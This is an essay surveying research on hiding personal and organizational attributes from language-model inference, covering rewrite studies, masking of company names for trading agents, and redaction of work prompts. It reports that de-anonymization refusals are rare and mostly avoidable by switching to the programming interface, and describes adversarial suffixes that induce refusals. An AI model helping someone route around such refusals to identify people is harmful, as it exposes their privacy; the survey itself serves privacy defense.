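People are not very good at noticing what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short texts from SynthPAI, the synthetic collection of Reddit-style comments. Each text allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. They spotted the right attribute 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

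The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information, succeeded 24% of the time when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general terms. Both Rescriber figures count only texts where it had found something to remove.

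One comment mentioned "driving them around", which revealed that its writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still pointed to a driver, while ChatGPT removed the clue by writing "interacting with them". Another comment was about a ghost in a Munich palace. ChatGPT removed the palace's name but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still infer the city. A participant hid the city better by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

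Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. It worked in 37% of cases, compared with 63% for deleting details, 67% for making them more general and 71% for making them ambiguous. The researchers selected these 124 rewrites to have similar numbers of successes and failures, so the percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.

People would probably be worse at hiding an attribute outside a study, because nobody would tell them which one to hide. But they might try harder if the text were about their own lives.

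### Refusals and deleted posts

People can't rely on models to protect their anonymity by refusing to name them. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models Desai and colleagues tested, but still less than 2% of the time through the programming interface. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments that way, compared with 323 through Claude Code, so someone who wants a name can avoid most refusals by using the programming interface.

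Yan and colleagues deliberately try to make models refuse. Their software adds a string of text to the end of a comment and revises the string until a model is likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or an apology. This reduced attribute inference to below 7% on four open models. But the comment itself is unchanged, so it still contains all the clues, and anyone can delete the added text. The method also probably offers little protection from a model that uses its guess without writing it down.

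Deleting old posts doesn't help with existing models either, since it doesn't change their weights. It could keep the posts out of future training data, but only if nobody has kept a copy.

### Hiding an organization

A company can remove the most obvious clues from its prompts, such as account details, copyright headers and server names. Desai and colleagues removed the account's email address when they tested refusals in Claude Code, but they had also turned off the tools. An agent needs tools for real work, and they can reintroduce the names that were removed.

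*From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, includes a way around this. Software between the model and the market data replaces each company's stock symbol with an alias. When the model requests data, the software restores the real symbol, then masks the results before the model receives them. The aliases change every session, so the model can't gradually work out what they stand for. Wexmoor Grid could do the same with its substations and servers.

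In that test, ten separate attackers recovered both the company and the date in at most 1.5% of cases. But the agents received mostly numbers, such as returns and volatility, which don't describe what a company does. Text is harder to mask. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), researchers showed models news with the names masked and asked which of four companies of similar size in the same sector it was about. Commercial models were right 62–74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets. A drug approval or a number of stores can be enough to identify a company. However, the models may have seen some of the news in training, and they had only four companies to choose from.

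Masking can also make a model perform worse. Wu and colleagues give the example of 10,000 layoffs, which are a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be good news at a profitable technology company. After masking, the two announcements look the same. GPT-4o-mini estimated the risk of a credit downgrade less accurately from masked earnings call transcripts than from unmasked ones. The researchers calculated that about 40% of the loss in accuracy came from evidence that was missing or that the model no longer picked out, and the rest came from the model interpreting the same passages differently.

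Work requests have a further problem, which is that the task itself can reveal the setting. Suppose Holroyd sends a more detailed message about the meter import, and Wexmoor's software redacts it:

"[COMPANY]'s import rejects the meter file for [DATE]. It expects 48 readings per meter, but that day has 50. [NAME] needs it working in the control room tonight."

The message contains no names, but a model could still infer the sector. Forty-eight readings a day is one every half hour, which is how the British electricity industry divides the day. Fifty half-hours make a 25-hour day, so the missing date is probably the day the clocks went back. The control room suggests that the company runs a network rather than only selling electricity.

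Wexmoor could remove more, leaving only "A script expects 48 values a day from each device, but one day has 50." This could come from a weather service or a hospital. But the model now has to guess whether the two extra values are a real hour of data or duplicates, and if it wrongly treats them as duplicates, its repair will delete an hour of readings. It also can't warn Holroyd about restarting a system that the control room depends on, because the message no longer mentions a control room.

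It is unclear how often this kind of redaction would work. AURA, TRACE and IntentAnony were built to protect individuals, and no published study seems to test whether such a tool can hide an organization's sector in work prompts. Repeated masking reduced GPT-4o-mini's success at naming companies to 9%, but a model could fail to name an electricity company and still infer that it sells electricity. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) recommends judging anonymizers by whether someone can still identify the people in a text, rather than by how many identifiers the software removed. A test for organizations would also need to check whether the model can still complete its task.
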